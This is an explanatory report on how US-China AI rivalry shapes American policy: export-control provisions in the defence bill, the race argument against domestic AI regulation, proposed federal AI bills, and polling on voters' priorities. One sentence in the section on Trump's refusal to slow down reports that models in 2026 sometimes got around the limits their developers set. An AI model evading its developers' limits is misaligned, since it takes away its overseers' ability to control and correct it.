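Under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to refuse every licence to export AI chips above a set performance level to companies from China and other countries of concern. Officials could not change that level for 18 months, according to the Korean newspaper Busan Ilbo's *美 국방수권법안에 반도체 3법… 삼성·SK 기존 중국공장 예외* (2026). If Trump signed the bill in late December, he could not relax the ban on Blackwell chips until about the end of June 2028, roughly seven months before he leaves office.

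The ban would not reduce Nvidia's current sales, but it would keep Blackwell chips out of trade talks, where Trump had once considered bringing them up.

Less powerful chips such as the H200 would stay available under conditions, including the 50 percent cap on volume from Trump's January rule. The Commerce Department would have to send Congress the application and the proposed licence at least 15 days before approving a sale. This is much weaker than the review Mast first proposed, because members would have time to complain but would normally have to pass another law to stop a sale.

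The bill would also require a licence when Chinese companies rent large amounts of computing power abroad. The November rule already does much of this, but Trump could suspend it as he did the rule on affiliates, and he could not suspend a law in the same way.

The location checks would apply to AI chips for data centres around the world, so South Korean buyers might need them too. The checks would help if a company like Megaspeed moved chips from Malaysia to China. Supporters also want the rental licences because location checks would not help if Alibaba used chips in Malaysia over the internet.

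The bill would give the Commerce Department 150 days to issue rules on chipmaking machines. The rules would cover the Dutch company ASML's immersion lithography machines, the most advanced kind that China can still buy, and some equipment for joining chips together. The bill exempts existing factories in China owned by companies from friendly countries, which should protect Samsung and SK Hynix. McGuire said in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that negotiators had softened the original bill but that it would still block several important tools.

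A smaller provision on distillation would give officials 210 days to decide whether to blacklist people who run networks of fake accounts to collect answers from American models.

### What Trump could still waive or veto

Neither Shepardson and Freifeld nor Busan Ilbo mentions a presidential waiver for the ban on Blackwell chips. Trump's officials could still license H200 sales up to the limit or refuse them altogether. Trump would also control enforcement. The Commerce Department took more than a year to add a single company to the Entity List, and it could be just as slow to write the rules the bill requires.

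Trump could veto the bill, but only as a whole. The US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) also covers the State Department, the intelligence agencies, water projects and forest management. In December 2020 he vetoed the annual defence bill for reasons unrelated to chips, and Congress overrode him within ten days.

Delay may be a bigger risk to the bill. This Congress ends on January 3, 2027. A president normally has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto a bill. If Congress adjourns during that period and he has not signed the bill, it can die without a veto that members could override. Trump said earlier in the year that he would sign nothing else until Congress sent him the SAVE America Act, which would tighten voter identification rules. The House planned in July to attach that act to the defence bill, but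 it is not among the divisions named in the December text. If the bill died, its supporters would have to start again in a Congress that Democrats control.

### The case against the bills

The White House says in its defense that Trump already runs "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history". His spokesman Kush Desai added that the Democrats now complaining had done nothing while Biden let important technology go abroad. The second claim is half right, because Biden's officials left the H20 legal but also wrote most of the controls that Trump inherited. Trump himself reopened sales of a chip as powerful as the H200.

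A better argument for the White House is that a president needs flexibility. Beijing can cut off rare earths at short notice, and looser chip rules are one of the few things it wants in return for supplying them. A law would make such a deal much harder. But it would also let Trump tell Xi truthfully that he had no power to allow Blackwell sales, which would give Beijing less reason to press for them.

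Nvidia has argued that the Chinese military hasn't bought its chips and that few Chinese customers wanted the H200. Roll Call reported that H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of Nvidia's data centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The claim about demand stopped holding that autumn, when Nvidia's licensed sales to China rose sharply. The claim about the military is hard to check because Nvidia often doesn't know who uses a chip after a customer resells it or rents it out.

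The Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, focused on the location checks. In September it told congressional leaders that the checks would reinforce "the perception that U.S. products and services cannot be trusted". Anthropic did not join the industry's campaign. Some evidence supports the council's warning, because the White House's proposal for such checks had already made Beijing suspicious of the H20. Buyers in South Korea or the Gulf might also dislike the checks, but they have few alternatives to American suppliers for the most advanced chips.

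The Dutch government calls the MATCH Act unacceptable because it would apply American law to a Dutch company's exports. Supporters can answer that after years of negotiation, ASML still sells China machines that Washington doesn't want it to have. But allies who feel coerced may be less willing to enforce the rules, and the Commerce Department can't inspect every factory itself.

Beijing objected as soon as the Senate moved to add the measures in July (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). Chinese commentators have since made arguments that overlap with Nvidia's. Chen Jing, of a Chinese technology institute, told Global Times that more controls would speed up China's own chip development and drive foreign customers away from American suppliers (*Washington uses Nvidia’s Huang as political leverage to expand tech restrictions*, 2026). Another analyst,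 Ma Jihua, described the questioning of Huang as a test of political loyalty.

Global Times is a Communist Party newspaper, so it would probably predict failure whatever its experts privately thought. But Chen conceded that tighter controls might delay China's access to some high-end chips, and complained that Washington was accepting heavy losses "merely to buy itself some time". Banks would probably agree, and think the delay worth the losses.

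### Chinese models in American companies

Chip controls don't restrict which AI models American companies download. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairmen of two House committees published a report on American businesses' use of Chinese open-weight models. Companies choose these models for their low price, easy customisation and good performance, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The report's examples include Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

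The chairmen consider companies' use of Chinese models a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open-weight models to replace them.

The Republican hawks are much closer to the White House on Chinese models, since Krishnan also worried about the world running on them. But their two proposals would work differently. A ban on Chinese models in federal contract work would protect some sensitive systems, but a company like DoorDash could keep using Chinese models in the rest of its business. It would have a reason to switch only if an American model were about as good and as cheap.

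## How is the race used in arguments over regulating AI at home?

Senators who agree that China must not win the AI race have used it to argue both for and against regulation. In June 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, warned that China might overtake the United States in AI and "set the rules of the game", and he wanted Congress to write American rules first. Two years later Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing called "Winning the AI Race", said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without burdening developers with "European-style regulations" (both quoted in Abiri 2025, *Mutually Assured Deregulation*). Axios calls the race "an all-purpose card" that can support almost any position on AI policy.

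Cruz's version has had more influence on federal policy, at least until 2026.

### Why winning is supposed to require fewer rules

The argument against regulation has three steps:

1. Safety rules cost American developers time and money.
2. Chinese developers face no such rules.
3. American rules will therefore hand China the lead.

The conclusion that Congress shouldn't regulate also depends on the US lead being worth more than whatever harm the rules would prevent. Politicians who make the argument rarely defend that assumption.

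**Do rules slow American companies?** That depends heavily on the rule. California and New York require large developers to report on safety, and in May 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed a similar bill in Illinois. They are unlikely to have done so if they thought safety reports would make them lose the race, although big companies can also afford to comply more easily than their smaller rivals.

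A licence to release each new model would be a much heavier burden. Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, argues that even this kind of rule can work quickly if the regulator has enough staff and fixed deadlines. His best example is American drug approval. The median review took 26.6 months before Congress reformed the system in 1992, and about 9.9 months in recent years. But in June 2026 David Sacks put the American lead in AI at six to nine months, so a review as long as today's median drug review would use up all of it. Abiri also concedes that badly designed rules do damage. The Dodd-Frank Act, passed after the 2008 financial crisis, raised American banks' costs by more than $50 billion a year, and small banks suffered most.

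The claim that China has no such rules is the weakest step in the argument. China has regulated recommendation algorithms since March 2022 and chatbots since August 2023. Before offering a chatbot to the public, a Chinese company must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the government, and the chatbot's answers must respect "core socialist values". Companies had registered 346 services by March 2025. Baidu held back its Ernie chatbot for roughly six months while regulators finished their assessment.

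The delay to Ernie shows that China has rules, but also that rules can slow a company down, which counts against Abiri's claim that they needn't. Beijing has tried to lighten the burden on companies. It dropped a general licensing requirement from the draft of its 2023 rules, and the final version covers only products for the public, so a laboratory can train a model and use it internally without going through the process. The Chinese rules also mainly restrict what a chatbot may say, and they do much less about the dangers that American safety bills address, such as a model helping someone to build a weapon. An opponent of regulation could therefore argue instead that China has no comparable *safety* rules, which is easier to defend.

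**Would rules give China the lead?** On one popular ranking of chatbots, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, according to Stanford figures that Abiri cites. It fell even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power as China and attracted nearly twelve times as much private investment. No federal law limited what American developers could release. Chinese developers caught up mostly by training models more efficiently and learning from published research. American rules could make it easier for them to catch up, but those two factors probably mattered much more.

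### "Mutually Assured Deregulation" and the best reply to it

Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the United States and China are racing, and asks whether giving up regulation would make either of them safer. He calls the policy he opposes the "Regulation Sacrifice". Its supporters believe that gaining a month does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a government should win the race before it regulates.

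He argues that sacrificing safeguards gains a country very little. Rivals copy new AI capabilities within months, so a government that drops its safeguards gets a brief lead and permanent risks. He expects those risks to grow from cyberattacks and disinformation to help with biological weapons, and eventually to AI that nobody controls. If each government drops safeguards because the other might, they end up about level and less safe. He calls this mutual in his title, an allusion to the Cold War doctrine of mutually assured destruction.

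There is some evidence that American statements affect the Chinese debate. Transformer recounts a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, just after the White House published its AI Action Plan. A Chinese participant complained that the plan's opening line, about a race for "global dominance", made things very hard for people arguing for guardrails in China. This is only one person's complaint, but it fits the mechanism Abiri describes.

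The best reply to Abiri uses his own evidence. If Chinese developers can match an American model within months, American rules can't keep a dangerous capability out of the world for long. A Chinese company could publish an equally capable open-weight model for anyone to download, leaving the United States with the burdens of regulation and little protection. In a related argument, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told the Senate in 2023 that pausing American development would just hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values".

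A short lead can also be valuable. Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, for example, gave selected organisations time to fix software flaws before attackers had similar tools. Abiri himself accepts that the sacrifice might be rational if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits.

This reply seems strong against a long American pause but much weaker against testing and security rules. American companies usually reach a dangerous capability first, so a rule that delays a release by a few weeks gives defenders more time. Rules that protect a model's weights from theft slow its spread to China. The Mythos example supports restraint as much as speed, since the head start was useful only because Anthropic limited the model's release.

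### California's SB 1047 and the repeal of Biden's order

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before releasing them. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to comply. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill because it would "let China take the lead on AI".

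Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected mainly that it regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of how people used them, so the veto is poor evidence that the warning about China worked. A year later he signed a milder law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI safety on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. On the same day the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 and reportedly cost far less to train. A week later Sacks cited R1 as proof that Trump had been right to revoke the order. He wrote that it had "hamstrung" American companies "without asking whether China would do the same".

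R1 can't have been the reason for a decision that Trump made the day it came out. Sacks also didn't explain how the order, which mostly required developers to report to the government, had held anyone back. DeepSeek had used Nvidia's H800, a chip designed to fit under Biden's first export limits, so supporters of chip controls could just as easily cite R1 as a reason to close loopholes sooner.

### Vance in Paris and the failed moratorium

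In February 2025, JD Vance took the argument to an international AI summit in Paris, where he told an audience of mostly European leaders that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". He also warned that authoritarian governments were using stolen AI to strengthen their militaries and surveillance, and advised Europeans against partnering with them. The United States and Britain then refused to sign the summit's closing statement, which China signed.

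The argument's biggest test in Washington was the fight over preemption, meaning federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. Congress had passed no general AI law, so most of the rules that companies disliked came from the states. In May 2025 the House narrowly passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI regulations for ten years. Supporters of this moratorium warned that without it the United States would lose the race to China.

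On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, led the effort after a compromise with Cruz fell apart. She wanted to protect state laws on children's safety and on the imitation of musicians' voices. The vote exaggerates the opposition, because Cruz and other supporters of the moratorium joined the majority once they knew they would lose. But the warning about China had not persuaded enough Republicans to keep the moratorium, even with the backing of the White House and most of the industry.

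### The order against state laws

House Republican leaders tried to attach a similar measure to the defence bill in late 2025 and failed again. Trump then acted on his own, signing an executive order on December 11. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described the United States as "in a race with adversaries for supremacy" and wrote that, to win, companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

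The order doesn't name China, and Trump's specific objections to state laws have little to do with it. He complained that 50 sets of rules are hard to comply with, especially for start-ups. He also accused states of forcing "ideological bias" into models, citing a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and of regulating beyond their borders. The complaint about 50 sets of rules is reasonable, but a strict national law would address it as well as a lenient one. Trump used the race to argue that the national standard should also be "minimally burdensome".

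An executive order can't cancel a state law, so Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose access to some of their remaining federal broadband money. He also asked his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override conflicting state rules, but not those on child safety or states' own use of AI.

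The White House (2026) recommended in March that Congress bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that it has "key foreign policy and national security implications". It also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. The document again mentions "global AI dominance" without naming China. If Congress had followed this advice, developers would have faced few AI-specific rules from the states or the federal government.

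Congress did not follow it, and some of the companies grew more comfortable with state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI had told the White House that a "patchwork" of state rules risked "undermining America's leadership position". By May 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, was praising "reverse federalism", in which large states pass similar laws that add up to a national standard. OpenAI's endorsement of the Illinois bill makes it hard to believe that state requirements for safety reports were ever a serious threat to America's position against China, though the company could consistently prefer one federal law and settle for matching state ones.

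### Faster permits for data centres

The comparison with China is more convincing when the subject is construction. Developers need electricity and buildings as well as chips, and China builds power plants quickly. Brett Guthrie, the Energy and Commerce chairman, argued for quicker broadband permits by comparing how fast the two countries had built high-speed railways. "We don't want to just do what China does," he added, as Roll Call reported. Jake Ellzey, a Texas Republican, said that investment in "advanced energy solutions" for data centres would keep the United States competitive.

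In July 2025, on the day his Action Plan came out, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centres. Biden had also called for faster construction, so using the race to argue for it is closer to bipartisan than the campaign against safety rules. In its March 2026 recommendations, the White House asked Congress to make it easier for data centres to build their own power plants, and to ensure that households' electricity bills didn't rise as a result.

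Local governments decide where most data centres can go, and the White House proposed to leave state zoning laws alone. Many communities have tried to block data centres, and some supporters of the projects now blame China for the opposition. Doug Kelly, who runs the industry-funded American Edge Project, claimed in 2026 that Chinese propagandists were running a coordinated campaign to persuade Americans to stop building. By the end of August that year, Trump was also saying China was behind the opposition, although residents who opposed data centres disagreed.

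### Who makes the argument, and what do they gain?

Companies have cited China in support of several different requests. The table draws on Transformer's account, which is critical of the companies, and on Abiri's reading of what they told the White House.

| Who | What they said about China | What they wanted or stood to gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The Chinese Communist Party is "determined to overtake us by 2030" | A voluntary federal partnership and relief from state rules; more data centres; freedom to train on copyrighted work |
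| Scale AI | China was spending three times more on AI than the United States | More military spending; it won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022 |
| Palantir | Either "we own AI" or China and Russia will | More military spending; it won contracts worth up to $10 billion |
| Andreessen Horowitz | SB 1047 would help China take the lead | Lighter rules for the AI companies it invests in |
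| American Edge Project, funded by Meta | State laws would "give China an opportunity to surge ahead" | Fewer state AI laws |
| Leading the Future | Some policies "enable China to gain global AI superiority" | The election of candidates friendly to the AI industry |

OpenAI's March 2025 submission, sent while the White House was preparing the Action Plan, is the most thorough example. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China and found that OpenAI had used it to support every one of its proposals. Some of the connections are plausible, since data centres affect how much AI a country can train and run. The connection to copyright is weaker. Chinese developers may well train on American books without paying, but that would also be a reason for the government to pay the authors.

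Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched the super PAC Leading the Future in August 2025, and it raised more than $100 million. Super PACs are campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Meta set up two of its own. The American Edge Project ran advertisements on Facebook and television urging Americans to "protect America's competitive edge".

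Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described the incentive this way: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done". The Senate's vote on the moratorium suggests she was exaggerating. An argument can also be true even if a company profits from it. Palantir would want Pentagon contracts whether or not China was close behind, so its sales are no evidence of how strong China is.

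Supporters of stricter policies invoke China too. Anthropic has cited it in arguing for tighter chip controls and for a federal capacity to test powerful models. In its 2025 submission to the White House, the company also supported the goal of American "dominance" and asked for fewer obstacles to building power supplies. It warned, much as OpenAI did, that if the government didn't remove those obstacles, American developers might have to move abroad, where "authoritarian regimes" were already courting them.

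This side also has wealthy backers. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a foundation funded by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It paid for work at CSET and RAND, two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy, and supported a fellowship that placed AI specialists in congressional offices and federal agencies. The foundation's former chief executive joined Anthropic in 2025. Transformer discloses that the foundation is also its main funder. By May 2026, super PACs aligned with Anthropic and with OpenAI were spending millions of dollars against each other.

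The two networks want different things, and the foundation doesn't sell chips or models. But a member of Congress who hears that China makes a policy urgent often hears it from someone whose employer or funder already wanted that policy.

### Trump's refusal to slow down

The argument against regulation came under much more pressure in 2026, as models became better at hacking and sometimes got around the limits their developers had set. In June, Trump issued two directives that were more cautious than his earlier ones, according to Klare (2026) in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. An order on voluntary reviews let the National Security Agency decide which new models were powerful enough to examine. A separate memorandum required the military and intelligence agencies to test AI systems rigorously while adopting them faster.

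People arguing for caution now cited China too. Michael Sulmeyer, a former Pentagon official, warned that China might be closer to having a model like Mythos than American policymakers hoped. If so, the United States needed to find and fix weaknesses in its software quickly, and had a reason to want AI companies to cooperate with the government.

On September 12 Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Elon Musk and Sam Altman publicly agreed. Trump rejected the idea the next day, according to ABC13 Houston's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report. He accepted that there could be some guardrails but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins".

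Trump's reply had less force than it would have had a year earlier, because the people asking for a slowdown ran three of the companies that were supposed to be winning the race. Two of those companies had cited China when asking the White House for help. Trump also assumed that the winner could control what it had built, which these company leaders doubted.

House Speaker Mike Johnson gave a softer version of Trump's position. He wanted "some guardrails" so that AI "doesn't run away", without losing the country's edge over China. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries wanted to slow development. Neither proposed concrete steps. Sacks told the executives that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it. That was a fair challenge to their sincerity, but he ignored the competition he had spent two years describing. A company that stopped would have to trust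 its American rivals, and perhaps DeepSeek, to stop too.

Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from Anthropic over his concerns about AI, proposed that the United States and China slow down together. This would remove the main objection to American restraint, if each side could verify the other's compliance. Politicians who proposed cooperation had already faced hostility. When Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists that spring, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting any other country set the global standard. Within weeks, Bessent was preparing to lead the administration's own AI talks with Beijing.

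### The White House Accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page agreement calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Amodei said it was only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

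The Accord let Trump respond to the alarm without giving up his claim that regulation would help China. The companies promised to police themselves, and he promised not to "stifle" the technology. He also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). But the Accord's text mentions possible future "laws or regulations", so a tougher policy remains possible.

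Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety around the time of the Accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Only days earlier, he had agreed with Xi Jinping to hold a dialogue on AI. He was willing to discuss particular dangers and incidents with Beijing, but not to accept a joint slowdown.

The administration has since made the Accord somewhat firmer. In early December its Super Intelligence Force gave the companies until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. In 2025 the White House's allies might have called this a gift to China, because auditors could slow a release if a company took their findings seriously.

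### What Congress proposed instead

In mid-September, senators had at least three AI proposals before them. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, was about to introduce a bill requiring a "kill switch" for AI, Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had a safety bill. None had a date for a vote, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc 2026). Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders to schedule one, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender 2026). House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena 2026).

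By December there were three more detailed proposals, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models.

- The FRONTIER Act, from the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, relies on independent organisations to check models and sets no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from the California Democrat Adam Schiff, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
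- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and the Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The government could also limit how fast a company's models improve, and developers would be liable for unintended harm their models did to other people.

None of the three would override stronger state laws. This is a large change from June, when Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. Trahan may have lost Republican support by dropping preemption, although she and Obernolte are still talking.

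China has little place in the case for these bills. Hashim and colleagues compare the bills by how well they would control dangerous AI, and don't mention China. The bills' opponents are much more likely to bring it up. FRONTIER would be the hardest to attack for slowing the US in its race with China, because outside checks without binding standards would delay companies very little. MONITOR's approvals could delay them by months if the regulator were short of staff.

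The SAFE AI Act is the most vulnerable to the race argument, because the Commerce Department could limit how fast Anthropic improves its models but not how fast DeepSeek does. Its sponsors could answer that the American lead in computing power gives the United States some room to slow down, or they could try to get Beijing to accept similar limits. Either answer would need support from people who have mostly worked on other problems. Tighter chip controls would protect the lead, while getting Beijing to accept limits would require the talks with China to cover the pace of development. Trump has so far refused to discuss slowing it.

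## How much do voters care about beating China in AI?

On September 13, 2026, Donald Trump refused to slow AI down, saying he wanted to keep the United States ahead of China. Later that month, the Associated Press and the polling centre NORC asked 2,140 American adults how important various goals should be in the government's approach to AI. About 80 percent rated keeping AI under human control as extremely or very important, and almost as many said the same about protecting workers. About half gave that rating to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer gave it to competing with countries like China. Competing with China ranked last of the six goals reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), which also included the environment and the economy.

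That is still a lot of people, but few politicians in Washington would rank the goal last, at least in public.

### How often does Washington bring up China?

There seems to be no good count of how often members of Congress or presidents have linked AI to China, by year and by party. Existing counts cover either AI or China. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI in bills, committee reports and research reports for Congress more than tripled from the 2017–18 Congress to the next. Zhang and Wang's *Studying the narrative of US policy towards China* found a surge in legislation about China between 2017 and 2022. Zhang's *A Congress Approaching Midterms that Reacts to Turbulent U.S.-China Relations* (2026) found that members introduced fewer bills overall in the second half of 2025, but a larger share of them referred to China.

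Even in Congress, China is one of many AI topics. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly Q1 2026* (2026) counted about 150 AI bills since January 2025 and around ten AI hearings in the first three months of 2026. Members asked about the security risks of Chinese AI, but also about data centres, jobs, chatbots for children and AI in toys.

The best comparison of the parties comes from Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group that used software to sort the topics in 28 AI hearings. Its announcement, *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), reported that Republicans were far more likely to bring up China and competitiveness, while Democrats talked more about discrimination, misinformation and labour. It gave no percentages.

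For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, a journalist later sorted 256 members of Congress by their public statements and bills. Nearly 70 percent of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats were generally critical. Keeping up with China was a recurring theme among the Republicans, and some Democrats shared the concern. The sorting was subjective, and about a dozen Democrats moved out of the "critical" group after the journalist asked members to check their labels.

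Hearing titles also give a rough idea of the change. Ted Cruz's 2016 hearing was about the "dawn" of AI. In February 2023 a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called *Economic Danger Zone*, whose full title referred to how America "competes to win the future versus China". By January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee had titled a hearing "Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party", Roll Call reported. Republicans chaired both House committees, so the titles are better evidence about Republicans than about Congress as a whole. That same month the Utah Republican Blake Moore complained that talk of winning the race had become "commonplace".

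We have only examples of how much presidents care about beating China in AI. Barack Obama's 2016 report on AI hardly treated it as a contest, while Trump's AI Action Plan opened by describing it as one. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with Joe Biden's senior officials "came back to China", according to Transformer.

### What do voters say about leading in AI?

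In spring 2025 RAND asked 2,000 people how important it was for the United States to be the world leader in AI development and use, on a scale from 0 ("unimportant") to 10 ("critical to U.S. national interest"). Thirty-seven percent chose 10, and another 35 percent chose a number from 6 to 9. People answered almost identically when RAND asked how concerned they would be if China became the leader, with 38 percent choosing 10.

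RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public agrees with the White House that AI is a contest America must win. Ratings of a single issue don't support so strong a conclusion. RAND also found that people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about China leading. RAND took this to mean that the worry is mostly about China rather than AI.

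People express less alarm when the question is worded in other ways. In summer 2025 Verasight asked 1,509 adults how concerned they were about "foreign nations winning the AI race". Only 16 percent were extremely concerned and 30 percent were not concerned at all, according to *A majority worry about other nations winning the AI race*. RAND had named China and asked people to imagine it in the lead, which probably explains some of the difference. The two surveys also used different response scales.

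The most recent large survey on American leadership in AI is Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (June 2026), which covers 3,488 adults. Forty-three percent said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI, 34 percent said somewhat important, and 22 percent said not too important or not at all important. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose the top two answers (54 percent to 34 percent), although leaders of both parties endorse the goal. The age gap was wider, with 56 percent of people 65 and over choosing those answers, compared with 26 percent of those under 30.

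Officials in Washington usually say the United States leads in AI, but only 12 percent of Pew's respondents agreed. Another 36 percent thought China was more advanced, and a third weren't sure.

### What happens when people have to choose?

Voters who accept the race argument have to give something up, so polls that make people choose test it better than polls that ask about one goal at a time. In 2025 Gallup worked on such a question with the Special Competitive Studies Project, Eric Schmidt's group. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports the results of a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters. Napolitan News Service (2026) polled 1,000 registered voters on March 9 and 10. In an older, undated poll, America's New Majority Project asked people nearly the same question before and after raising the threat of China.

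| Poll | Cautious answer | Answer favouring speed | Cautious | Speed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep safety and data security rules, even if AI develops more slowly | Develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer of those rules | 80% | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Develop AI carefully to manage risks to the United States | Advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | About 80% | About 20% |
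| Napolitan News Service, March 2026 | Limited regulation is the bigger risk | Strict regulation that might let countries like China lead is the bigger risk | 43% | 33% |
| America's New Majority Project, before raising China | Limit rapid development | Allow rapid development | 66% | 19% |
| America's New Majority Project, after raising China | Limit development | Develop AI as quickly as possible | 50% | 33% |

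More people chose caution in every poll, but the margins varied widely. Gallup's question did not mention China, and the only drawback it gave for rules was delay. Fox News's question did mention China, but it offered a choice between "careful" and "rapid", which favored caution because few people want to oppose being careful. Napolitan's question presented Chinese leadership as a possible result of strict rules and let people say they weren't sure, which 23 percent did. It also asked which course was riskier, not which policy people wanted, so its narrower margin isn't all due to China.

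In Change Research's March 2025 survey, most voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI and slow China's progress. But when the company asked 2,702 registered voters directly in April 2026 about stricter AI rules that could mean ceding that lead to China, a majority still wanted the rules. More Republicans favoured them than opposed them, according to *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026).

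The sponsor matters as well, because whoever pays for a poll can choose which options it offers. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the advocacy group AI Policy Institute, found that mandatory safety standards beat every alternative it tested. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) reported on a survey paid for by a coalition of artists' organisations, which found guardrails more popular than leading China in technology. Gallup's partner had the opposite interest, since Schmidt founded it to help America compete, and this makes the 80 percent in their poll harder to dismiss.

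### Does hearing about the race change people's minds?

In the before-and-after poll, support for rapid development rose by 14 points after the pollsters raised the threat of China, which suggests that hearing about the threat changes some people's views. But respondents could see what had changed between the two questions, and some may have given the answer they thought was expected.

A randomised experiment avoids this problem by showing different people different messages. *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, part of a January 2019 report, describes one. All the respondents first read that leading analysts believed an AI arms race was beginning. Some then read one of three short news articles:

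- The United States should invest heavily in AI to stay ahead of China, with a quote from a National Security Council official.
- An arms race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war, with a quote from Elon Musk.
- An arms race could increase that risk, with a quote from the physicist Stephen Hawking about using AI for the good of all people.

The researchers then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind, and whether it should work hard to cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. People weakly agreed with both. The "stay ahead" article hardly changed their answers. Only Musk's warning had a clear effect, reducing agreement with military investment by 27 percent.

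This is some evidence that the race message is weaker than politicians assume. But even people who saw no article had read about an arms race, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the race message. It also took place years before ChatGPT, and its questions were about weapons, not safety rules or chips.

Party loyalty may influence voters more than the message does. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the end of May, 66 percent of Republicans and 71 percent of Democrats said AI was advancing too quickly. In an AP-NORC poll in late September, after Trump had rejected a slowdown, 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats said AI was developing too quickly (Labow 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two pollsters used different samples and questions, so the lower Republican figure is only weak evidence that Republicans followed Trump.

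### Jobs and electricity bills in the midterms

Most voters' worries about AI are about domestic issues such as jobs and electricity costs. In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,397 adults in March 2026, 80 percent were very or somewhat concerned about AI. Seventy percent expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, up from 56 percent a year earlier, although only 30 percent of people with jobs worried that AI would make their own obsolete. People opposed an AI data centre in their community by 65 percent to 24 percent, and 72 percent of the opponents cited electricity costs. *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in which Quinnipiac announced these results, does not mention China.

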